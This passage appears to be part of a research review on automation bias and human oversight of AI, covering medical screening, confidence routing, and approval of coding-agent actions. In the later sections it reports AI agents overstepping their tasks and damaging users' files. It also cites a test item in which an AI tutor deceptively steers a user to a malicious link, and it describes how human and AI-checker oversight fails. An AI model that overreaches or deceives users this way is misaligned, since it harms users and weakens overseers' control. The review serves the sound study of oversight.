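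People who choose when to ask an AI for advice can still be misled by its wrong answers. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, could consult a language model whenever they wished. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the six cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

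People are probably most likely to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is also when it influences them most. Cîrlig's trainees changed 27% of the readings in which their initial confidence was two out of five, but only 3.6% of those in which it was five. This influence can be useful, because people who are unsure are more likely to be wrong and have more to gain from help. But a system that errs mainly on difficult cases would give its worst advice to the people least able to reject it.

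*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* includes two experiments that differed only in whether participants had to request the advice or received it automatically. In both, people who had AI advice withheld judgement more often and answered more accurately when money was at stake. The incentive to be careful therefore seems to matter either way, although comparing separate experiments cannot show which arrangement leads to less over-reliance.

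In a related approach, the system controls when advice appears. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) presents an algorithm that offers advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with it than when advice was always present, and they responded to the advice more positively. It also helped people learn and preserved their own strengths at the task. However, people may come to treat silence as approval. If the system fails to predict that a radiologist will miss a tumour, it gives her no warning, and she may look less carefully because she expects one.

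### What explanations add

People can miss an AI's mistakes even when they can see its reasoning. In Buçinca's experiment, participants who saw the AI's suggestion immediately also saw the list of ingredients it had recognised, so they could have noticed that the rice was missing. They still found the right ingredient on only 8% of the questions that the AI got wrong. Adding a warning when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Every participant who had AI advice also had access to explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

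Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general view about when to follow an AI system and seldom study each explanation it gives. In their account, people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, a company blog post, describes an experiment that fits this account. Hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased AI tool to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems, and their accuracy fell by eleven percentage points even though the tool explained its answers.

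Many explanations also reveal less about the AI than they appear to. Sánchez points out that systems often generate them after the prediction, as an approximation of what influenced it. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and a small change in the input can alter the explanation. A radiologist who finds such an explanation convincing may trust the prediction more without being better able to tell whether it is right.

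Explanations are more likely to reduce over-reliance when they point people to evidence they can check quickly and know how to judge. A mark on a brain scan does this for an experienced radiologist, who can recognise a harmless loop in the marked artery. In Kim's study, the same mark made junior radiologists more doubtful, presumably because they were less able to tell a loop from an aneurysm. A written argument for a diagnosis usually takes longer to check than a mark on an image.

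People also need a reason to look at the explanation. Buçinca's participants did better when the AI was wrong if they had to pause before seeing the same information. Explanations and a forced pause may therefore work better together than either alone, though this experiment could not separate their effects.

### Who is most exposed

People who use AI for advice are still substantially exposed to its errors, even though they can see the evidence and make the decision themselves. The published rates vary too much to support a single estimate. The more consistent finding is that the people most easily misled are often those the advice helps most. In Kim's study, the least experienced radiologists were the most affected by false alarms and also the only group whose detection of aneurysms clearly improved. The most experienced group already found 94% of aneurysms without the tool, and it mainly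 helped them work faster, cutting their average reading time from 154 to 118 seconds.

Experience protects people better against some errors than others. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists scored more than three times as high as very experienced ones on a measure of bias towards suggestions that overstated the suspicion of cancer. This agrees with Kim's results for false alarms. But the very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which even experts followed wrong advice after learning that the system was unreliable.

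In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants gave the AI's estimate less weight. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this could also lead them to ignore good advice, since the measure does not distinguish good advice from bad. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference, but nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, so the trial provides little evidence about experienced cardiologists.

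Time pressure seems to increase people's dependence on advice, although the evidence is mixed. Rosbach's experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. They overturned a correct answer 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it, but the average weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. When they did overturn a correct answer, their new estimate was wrong by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 points without it, though this difference comes from very few cases and could be chance.

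A countdown also poorly simulates the pressure of a long list of waiting patients. Rosbach and colleagues cite other experiments in which people relied on automation less when time was short. This can happen if reading the advice takes time that people would rather spend on the case. A hospital's rush hours may therefore not have the same effect as a ten-second timer.

Fear of blame can lead to needless scans even when radiologists have judged the image correctly. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

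## When cases or subtasks are divided between person and AI

A radiologist who gets advice from a tool still sees every scan, so she can overrule the tool. Dividing the work takes some cases or subtasks away from her. An organisation can divide work in three main ways. It can route cases by the AI's confidence, so that the AI settles the high-confidence cases and people take the rest. It can have a person and an AI judge every case independently, with someone else arbitrating when they disagree. It can also split each task into subtasks, such as having software extract the dates from a contract while a lawyer interprets the clauses.

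Automation bias requires someone to see the AI's output. If software settles a benefit claim alone, no official can defer to it, but no official can catch its mistake either. The total number of wrong decisions is

(AI's cases × AI's error rate on them) + (people's cases × people's error rate on them)

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month. The software settles the 6,000 it is most confident about and gets 1% of them wrong, so 60 wrong decisions go out without an official seeing them. Officials decide the other 4,000 and get 8% wrong, which is 320. More careful officials could reduce the 320 but not the 60. The officials' error rate is higher partly because they get the harder claims, and the software would probably do worse on those too, so comparing 8% with 1% could mislead a manager into giving the software more claims.

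The cases that people still see also come with information about how the AI sorted them. If an official knows that she received a claim because the software was unsure, she has reason to distrust its guess. A radiologist who receives a mammogram marked "high risk" has reason to suspect cancer before she looks at it. People can therefore still rely too heavily on the AI's sorting, even if the AI gives no diagnosis.

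### How screening programmes divide the reading

Breast screening is the main example of divided work. In most countries outside the United States, two radiologists review each mammogram separately and an arbitration panel settles disagreements, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious is recalled for more tests. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but needs twice the staff, so many programmes hope AI can do some of the work.

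*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies with about a million examinations and sorts them by workflow. The table shows how each workflow changed the numbers of cancers found and women recalled, compared with the programme's usual reading. It uses one scenario per study, as the review's pooled analysis did.

| Workflow | What the AI does | Studies | Cancers found | Women recalled |
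|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reader with arbitration | Replaces one radiologist; a person settles disagreements | 5 | −9% to +49% | −7% to +25% |
| Either-positive recall | Replaces one radiologist; a suspicion from either leads to recall | 1 | No change | +90% |
| On-screen support | Marks the image; radiologists decide | 2 | +25% to +54% | −1% to +13% |
| Triage with automatic negatives | Clears low-scoring examinations; people read the rest | 2 | −5% to −1% | −22% to −10% |
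| Triage with automatic negatives and recalls | Also recalls women with the highest scores | 2 | −2% to +3% | −19% to −8% |
| Triage without automatic decisions | Sets the number of radiologists who read each examination | 1 | +20% | +5% |

On-screen support is advisory, since radiologists still read everything. In the two studies of it, detection rose by an average of 31%, but the confidence interval runs from a 10% fall to a 91% rise. Across the three kinds of triage, detection was 2% higher than usual, which could be chance, and recalls were 11% lower.

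The results for triage look reassuringly consistent partly because, as Sossavi and colleagues point out, each triage study set its threshold to preserve the programme's existing detection rate. Nine of the 13 studies were simulations, in which researchers ran an AI system on old mammograms and worked out what would have happened. If software clears some examinations in a simulation and the radiologists' original decisions stand for the rest, the number of cancers detected can only stay the same or fall.

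In a simulation by Yala and colleagues, the software cleared 19% of examinations and missed one of the 173 cancers that radiologists had found. In another by Dahlblom and colleagues, it halved the number of readings and missed six of 127. Radiologists had caught those six, but in a real programme that used this workflow, nobody would have looked at the images.

A wrong automatic recall is less dangerous than a wrong automatic negative. A woman recalled by mistake may face an anxious wait and a needless biopsy, but someone examines her and can discover the error. If the software wrongly clears a woman, she may not be examined again until her next screening or until she develops symptoms.

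Either-positive recall avoids this problem because neither the AI nor the radiologist can dismiss a case the other has flagged, but it can produce a great many false alarms. In the German study in the table, recalls rose from 13% to 25% of women without any increase in detection, although this is a worst case because the simulation left out the usual consensus meeting. In a Turkish study of the same rule with a different system and threshold, recalls were slightly lower than usual, so the rule alone does not determine how many women are recalled.

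Only seven of the 13 studies checked women with negative results against a cancer registry. The other six counted only the cancers that screening found, so they could not reveal any that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

### What the Swedish trial says about automation bias

The review included early results from a Swedish randomised trial that compared AI-supported mammography screening with ordinary double reading in about 106,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, were slightly less common with AI support (1.55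 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but this difference could be due to chance.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. The software never cleared anyone by itself. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which reduced the number of readings by 44%.

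The arrangement also included advice. The researchers told radiologists to read the images before turning on the marks around suspicious areas. This followed the answer-first order, except that radiologists could see the score from the start. The researchers also told them to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

If a low score reassured a radiologist and she missed a cancer, the trial counted that cancer among the misses. The 80.5% therefore includes any harm from automation bias, and the arrangement still found more cancers than double reading. A programme choosing between these two workflows can use this result without knowing how often radiologists deferred to the software.

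The trial cannot show how often they did so, because it did not record what the same radiologist would have concluded without the score. Some may have dismissed visible tumours with low scores, while the marks may have helped others find a larger number. The trial also tested the scores, the marks, the single reading and the recall instruction together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also does not support letting software clear examinations alone, since at least one radiologist read every image. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, so the results may not apply to less experienced readers.

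The rise in sensitivity also needs interpretation. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, 76 more, but the published rates imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers, only about 11 fewer. Since the groups were similar at the start, most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light during follow-up if screening had missed them. Finding them early could be a real benefit, or some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

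Omission errors seem most likely in low-scoring examinations. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined a commercial model that also scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Its older version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. At that rate, in a programme that finds 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, radiologists would find about one cancer in every 18 examinations with the top score and one in every 1,100 of the others. After reading hundreds of normal images in a row that the software rated low or intermediate risk, a radiologist has little reason to expect cancer in the next one.

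The same study found that only 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, had received the top score, so the Swedish rule would have sent more than half of them to a single reader. Some were probably too small to see at the time, so a second reader would not have caught them all. The newer version of the model gave the top score to 94% of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers. An upgrade can therefore make an AI better at flagging the cancers radiologists already find without helping much with those they miss.

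Studies of ordinary practice have also reported large gains, but they are harder to interpret. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled five non-randomised studies and found 22% more cancers with AI. Three randomised or paired trials gave an average increase of 13%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that confounding would produce this pattern, for example if the clinics or women in the AI group differed from the others.

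### Why arbitration misses shared errors

In independent parallel reading, the first human reader does not see the AI's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. This prevents deference to the AI but not shared errors, because an image that the radiologist and the AI both wrongly clear never reaches arbitration.

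In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how many of an AI's mistakes arbitration would correct. They used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, which three specialists had already labelled independently. In the simulated workflow, the AI and one specialist each gave an answer, and a second specialist's label settled any disagreement. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the AI and the two specialists. The ranges in the table cover the three possible pairs of specialists.

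| Disease | AI's false alarms corrected | AI's missed cases corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 230–338 of 358 | 2–20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 65–70 of 72 | 17–20 of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 490–492 of 492 | 0–1 of 2 |

In this workflow, both specialists must disagree with the AI to correct it. This is easy when the AI raises a false alarm, because specialists rarely see disease in a healthy eye. Macular degeneration is harder to recognise. One specialist saw it in 17% of the photographs and another in only 8%, compared with 14% in the final labels. When the AI missed a case, at least one of the two specialists usually missed it too.

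People also share errors, so arbitration with an AI was not necessarily worse than arbitration between people. Three specialists working without the AI found 84.5% of macular degeneration cases. When the AI replaced one of them, two of the three possible pairs of specialists found 91.6% and 95.0% of cases, and the third found 84.2%. The workflow with the AI also needed about half as many human readings. A clinic would therefore have to test the AI with its own specialists, because the AI's accuracy alone would not show which cases both the AI and the specialists miss.

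Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the software. The final labels also drew on the same specialists' initial answers, which may have favoured the all-human workflow. More importantly for automation bias, the arbitrators read the cases independently, without knowing the AI's answer. An arbitrator in a real clinic might see that answer and defer to it. Baek and colleagues suggest having each reader record an answer before seeing the others, and revealing the answers only if they disagree.

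Arbitration can also use up much of the time the AI saves. In two of the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, replacing a radiologist with AI roughly quadrupled the number of cases needing arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, which used live readings, the same change reduced that number by 21%. The AI's threshold probably explains part of the difference, since a more sensitive setting creates more disagreements. A panel with four times its usual caseload may have less time to examine each image, and the simulations could not show how that would affect the panel's judgement.

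Results can also depend on which person the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation, tested the AI in place of each reader in turn. The researchers expected lower detection when it replaced the second reader, because second readers in that programme were more experienced and more accurate. A manager told only that "AI and one radiologist" read each image would not know which reader the AI had replaced.

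### Routing questions by the AI's confidence

Parallel reading still requires a person to judge every case. Confidence routing avoids this, but it works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and a person would be right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using 1,886 questions on general knowledge, science, long documents and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was being deceptive. They collected answers from 420 lay raters and the language model GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

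The researchers left out one set of questions that were too easy for the model, and used 40% of the rest to set the confidence thresholds. On the remaining 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Giving people the questions on which the model was less confident raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers.

Perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. The next table shows why confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer.

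| Who was right | Questions | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the model | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The model was least confident about questions that people also got wrong. Its low confidence is therefore a better sign that a question is hard than that a person can answer it. Of the 85 questions that people got right and the model got wrong, people received only nine, and the model answered the other 76.

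On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Deception questions made up a fifth of the test but a third of the questions that only people got right. Routing by confidence may therefore fail on the kind of problem where an organisation most wants human oversight, one where the AI is confident that nothing is wrong.

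Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had only 5.4% power to detect such a small gain, so a repeat would detect a true gain of this size only about one time in 20. They also let raters use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively, so the human answers were not fully unaided. Experts might have rescued more questions, particularly in science.

The researchers also tried to help people with the questions about which the model was least confident. On 122 of these, the raters' majority answer was right 35% of the time without the study's assistance, compared with 50% on the full test. People who take over an AI's doubtful cases are likely to get a larger share wrong than when they handled every case.

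In one version, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. When the model's main answer was right, their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, and raters did adopt one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong.

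The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than it may look, because on average raters did not do worse when the model was wrong. In those cases, one of its two suggestions could still be correct. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals also suggests the difference between the two gains is just short of statistically significant. The result does show that telling people a case is doubtful isn't enough to make them good at spotting which suggestion is wrong.

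### Splitting a task into subtasks

Xu and colleagues also had the model break each of the low-confidence questions into subtasks, about nine on average. The model passed roughly a fifth of the subtasks to people, those on which its confidence was below 0.8, and then combined all the answers into a final one. In principle, this directs people's effort to the subtasks where the model needs help.

The method worked best for questions made up of separate facts. When a question required several searches, people could look up the uncertain facts and let the model combine them, and accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people supplied almost none of the subtask answers. The model alone also scored 62.5%, so this gain seems to come from replacing people's answers with the model's.

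Unlike showing the top two answers, splitting the task did not help people more when the model was right than when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points when the model was right and rose by 1.2 points when it was wrong, but either change could be due to chance. Since the method had no clear benefit in either case, the lack of an uneven benefit is little reason to use it as a safeguard.

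Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of over-reliance to raters working without seeing the model's answers. But they also describe in detail an interface that displayed the model's proposed answer and confidence for each subtask. Raters therefore probably did see the answers, so the study does not establish that hiding them prevented over-reliance.

The deception questions reveal a more serious problem. After the model split them up, every final answer was wrong on all 17 in this part of the test. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned the conversation into ten subtasks about matters such as weeds and groundcover plants. None of them asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. (One summary in the paper gives the deception result as a change of zero points, but the detailed results show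 an accuracy of zero.)

People can answer every subtask correctly and still miss an error of this kind, because the model made it when framing the question. In Daniel's disability claim, an official might correctly confirm the date of his injury, his medication and that he can walk 200 metres. If no subtask covers how often he can walk that far, the final decision can still be wrong. Someone therefore needs to compare the list of subtasks with the original question before anyone starts answering them.

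Splitting also works badly when the parts depend on one another. On 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Some questions required combining several pieces of chemical evidence, and sometimes the model answered every subtask with high confidence, passed none to a person and still reached the wrong conclusion. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but it shows that high confidence on each subtask does not guarantee that the answers fit together.

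### When people choose what to delegate

In the arrangements so far, a threshold or a fixed rule decides what reaches a person, but people can also decide when to let an AI act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. In one type of round, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer without anyone checking first. A wrong answer could lose the team points and barred the whole team from that question. Teams could stop the AI from answering by muting it for the rest of the game.

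Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and together the teams captured 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. Over-reliance was therefore more common than under-reliance when teams delegated, but under-reliance tended to last longer. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's figure for average timing, so they are best treated as approximate.

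The tournaments also had advice rounds, in which teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then made a final choice. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in these rounds. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where one could have helped them, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Evidently, people who are too slow to stop an AI that acts alone can also be too reluctant to accept its advice.

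When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Adding a second AI as a check may therefore make some shared errors harder to correct, because people can treat the system that agrees with them as confirmation.

Quiz players had favourable conditions for learning when to delegate. They knew the subject, cared about winning and found out almost immediately whether the AI had been right. They also became better at choosing between conflicting AI answers as the tournament went on. An official who lets software settle a group of claims gets no such feedback unless someone audits the decisions or a claimant appeals, so she could keep delegating the wrong claims for months.

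## When the AI does the work and a person approves it

Approving the software's work is difficult, even though requiring an official's agreement before any claim goes out seems to solve the main problem with divided work. The official has to find a rare mistake in finished, plausible work, usually without having seen how the software produced it. In Daniel's case, she would have to doubt a tidy draft's statement that he can walk 200 metres before she had any reason to open his file.

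### How checking fades

Suppose the software gets one draft in 50 wrong, and a new approver checks every draft against its file, which takes her forty minutes each time. There is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that the first 50 drafts she checks will all be correct. If they are, she spends most of a working week finding no errors while other claimants wait, so she decides to check only one draft in five from then on.

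Even if her checks catch every mistake in the drafts she examines, she will now find only one mistake per 250 drafts, on average. If she judges the software by the mistakes she finds, it looks five times as reliable as it is, which seems to justify checking even less. Sooner or later she signs a wrong draft without opening the file. Her screen looks the same as when she signs a correct one, and she will probably find out only if the claimant appeals or someone audits the decision.

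Complacency can develop this way in a conscientious person, because each step is a reasonable response to what she has seen. But as she checks less, she also gets less evidence about how often the software is wrong.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

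The decline fits the mechanism, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, which may explain part of the decline. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main problem, since more than four-fifths of the testers missed the command early on. They may already have had the habit of clicking "approve". They also had less to lose from a mistake because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects.

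### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, along with the tiring task of monitoring the rest. The operator no longer practises the skills she will need when something goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before. In the benefit office, an official who has not assessed a claim from scratch for two years would have to spot a bad assessment drafted by the AI.

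In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, people tended to perform better while the system worked (a correlation of 0.51) but worse when it broke down and they had to take over (−0.34). They also tended to be less aware of the situation (−0.29), although this result varied more between experiments.

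The trade-off was steepest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting a decision. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Software handling Daniel's file would make the same change if it went from listing what each document says about walking to proposing "refuse". Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of what is going on when they choose the action themselves. Advice can also move from analysis to selection when it recommends a decision.

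The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Taking over from a system that has stopped is also different from noticing that a working system has produced a bad draft. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that experimental data can predict how people will perform in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to be wary of letting software select decisions, but we cannot use it to predict how many errors an approver will miss.

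### Users, designers and organisations

An approver's attitude is only one cause of missed errors. Kahn and colleagues use accidents to show how users, designers and organisations each contribute to them.

Their example for users is Tesla's Autopilot. Jon McNeill, then the company's president, tested the system shortly before its first fatal US crash and wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails or calls. He presumably knew the system's limits better than most drivers. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and added more prominent alerts through a software update, but Tesla required no training, and drivers could ignore some of the new safety features. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update a few months later.

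Kahn and her co-authors take their example of design problems from aviation. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and the many alerts made it very hard for them to recognise what was happening. Analysts also worried that automation designed to protect pilots from their own errors had eroded their flying skills, which would be a severe case of Bainbridge's irony. We can't tell from a single accident how much the alerts contributed and how much the loss of skill did.

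The closest case to a person approving an AI's work is the US Army's Patriot missile system. In 2003 it misidentified and shot down two coalition aircraft in Iraq, killing three people. The Army preferred to run Patriot automatically, and its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Yet in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who calls such a system "de facto a fully automated system" when badly trained staff operate it.

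The US Navy took the opposite approach with its similar AEGIS system. The Navy had several trained sailors help identify each aircraft and warned them that the equipment could fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, already fighting Iranian ships, reported it as military and descending. Training people to distrust a system therefore does not ensure that they will reject its output only when it is wrong.

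### Approving an AI agent's actions

A Patriot operator confirmed one target at a time, but a programmer using an AI agent may face dozens of requests for approval in an afternoon. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents and the loss of skill both weaken oversight. The user has to pursue her own goal while authorising actions, judging results and anticipating side effects, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them. As she hands over more work, she also gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge.

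Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users could become even less careful about what they approve.

This is a position paper that relies on other people's studies. Some concern people who write essays with a chatbot, and others rely on what programmers report about their own attention. They make skill loss plausible but don't measure how many more errors someone misses after a year of approving an agent's work. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users only have results to evaluate, while agent users are asked to authorise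 actions. The difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether people will adapt.

The table gives usage data for Claude Code. The first three figures come from Anthropic's article on auto mode, and the last two come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% | Most commands are probably safe |
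| Plans that users reject | 39% | Users may dislike a plan that contains no error |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission prompts bypassed | 25% | Some users may have other safeguards |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by 750 sessions | People who keep using the product may differ from those who stop |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | Someone who approves each step has less need to interrupt |

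The 97% does not measure over-reliance, for the same reason that a low override rate does not. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may not measure trust either, because people may approve out of habit or fatigue, or to keep moving. A company that gives an agent more freedom because staff keep saying yes could be misreading them.

Experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but many interruptions do not catch errors. In Claude's own classification of the reasons, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were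 involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

Many prompts also give too little information for anyone to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the reports exclude cases where a prompt prevented damage, they cannot show how often approval works.

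Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to stop an agent from going beyond its task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote rules in advance about which actions an agent could take freely, which it could never take and which it had to ask about. This blocked less overreach than a standard design with a human in the loop. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still took place. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts about such actions than people in the other groups but approved a larger share of them. That comparison is not quite fair, because the rule-writers saw prompts only for actions they had earlier chosen not to forbid.

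### Replacing the approver with a second AI

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which another AI model checks each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans since August 2026. The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with 1,053 people. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, but the difference between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

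The checker let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers had rejected only six of those, or about 5%. Keeping human approval in its existing form as a backup would therefore have stopped very few of the remaining errors.

People could still add something if they were judging whether they had asked for an action, rather than whether it was dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If someone says "clean up old branches" and the agent sets out to delete shared copies of the code from a server, the user knows better than any checker whether she meant that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes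 changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether the AI label matters

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers that tested the "standard reassurance" that a human will check what the AI does. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, which publicised the experiment, quotes one of the researchers on this reassurance.

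Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI system. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

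Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they believed it came from an AI. Their marks were on average 1.59 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.39 points when they believed it came from a colleague, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient mark, the label made no clear difference, with average gaps of 1.81 points for the AI and 1.93 for the colleague.

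The label made little difference in the experiment with physicians that Sánchez cites, but the Greek result suggests that it can matter, though only for some errors. The Greek result also shows that approval is a weak check whatever the label. The teachers had the evidence in a five-item list and had not first seen a long run of correct marks, yet when the proposed marks were three points wrong, their own marks were still wrong by about half that amount or more.

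Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed more competent. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. The effect of the AI label was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. An organisation should at least not assume that the staff most confident with technology will make the best approvers.

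The strongest evidence that people don't simply defer to AI comes from fact-checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Yet the same people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Both findings can hold because people may cling to a view they have already formed, but may never form one if they see a confident answer first. People who approve an AI's work are more likely not to form their own view, because the work is already finished when they see it.

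### When approval is a real check

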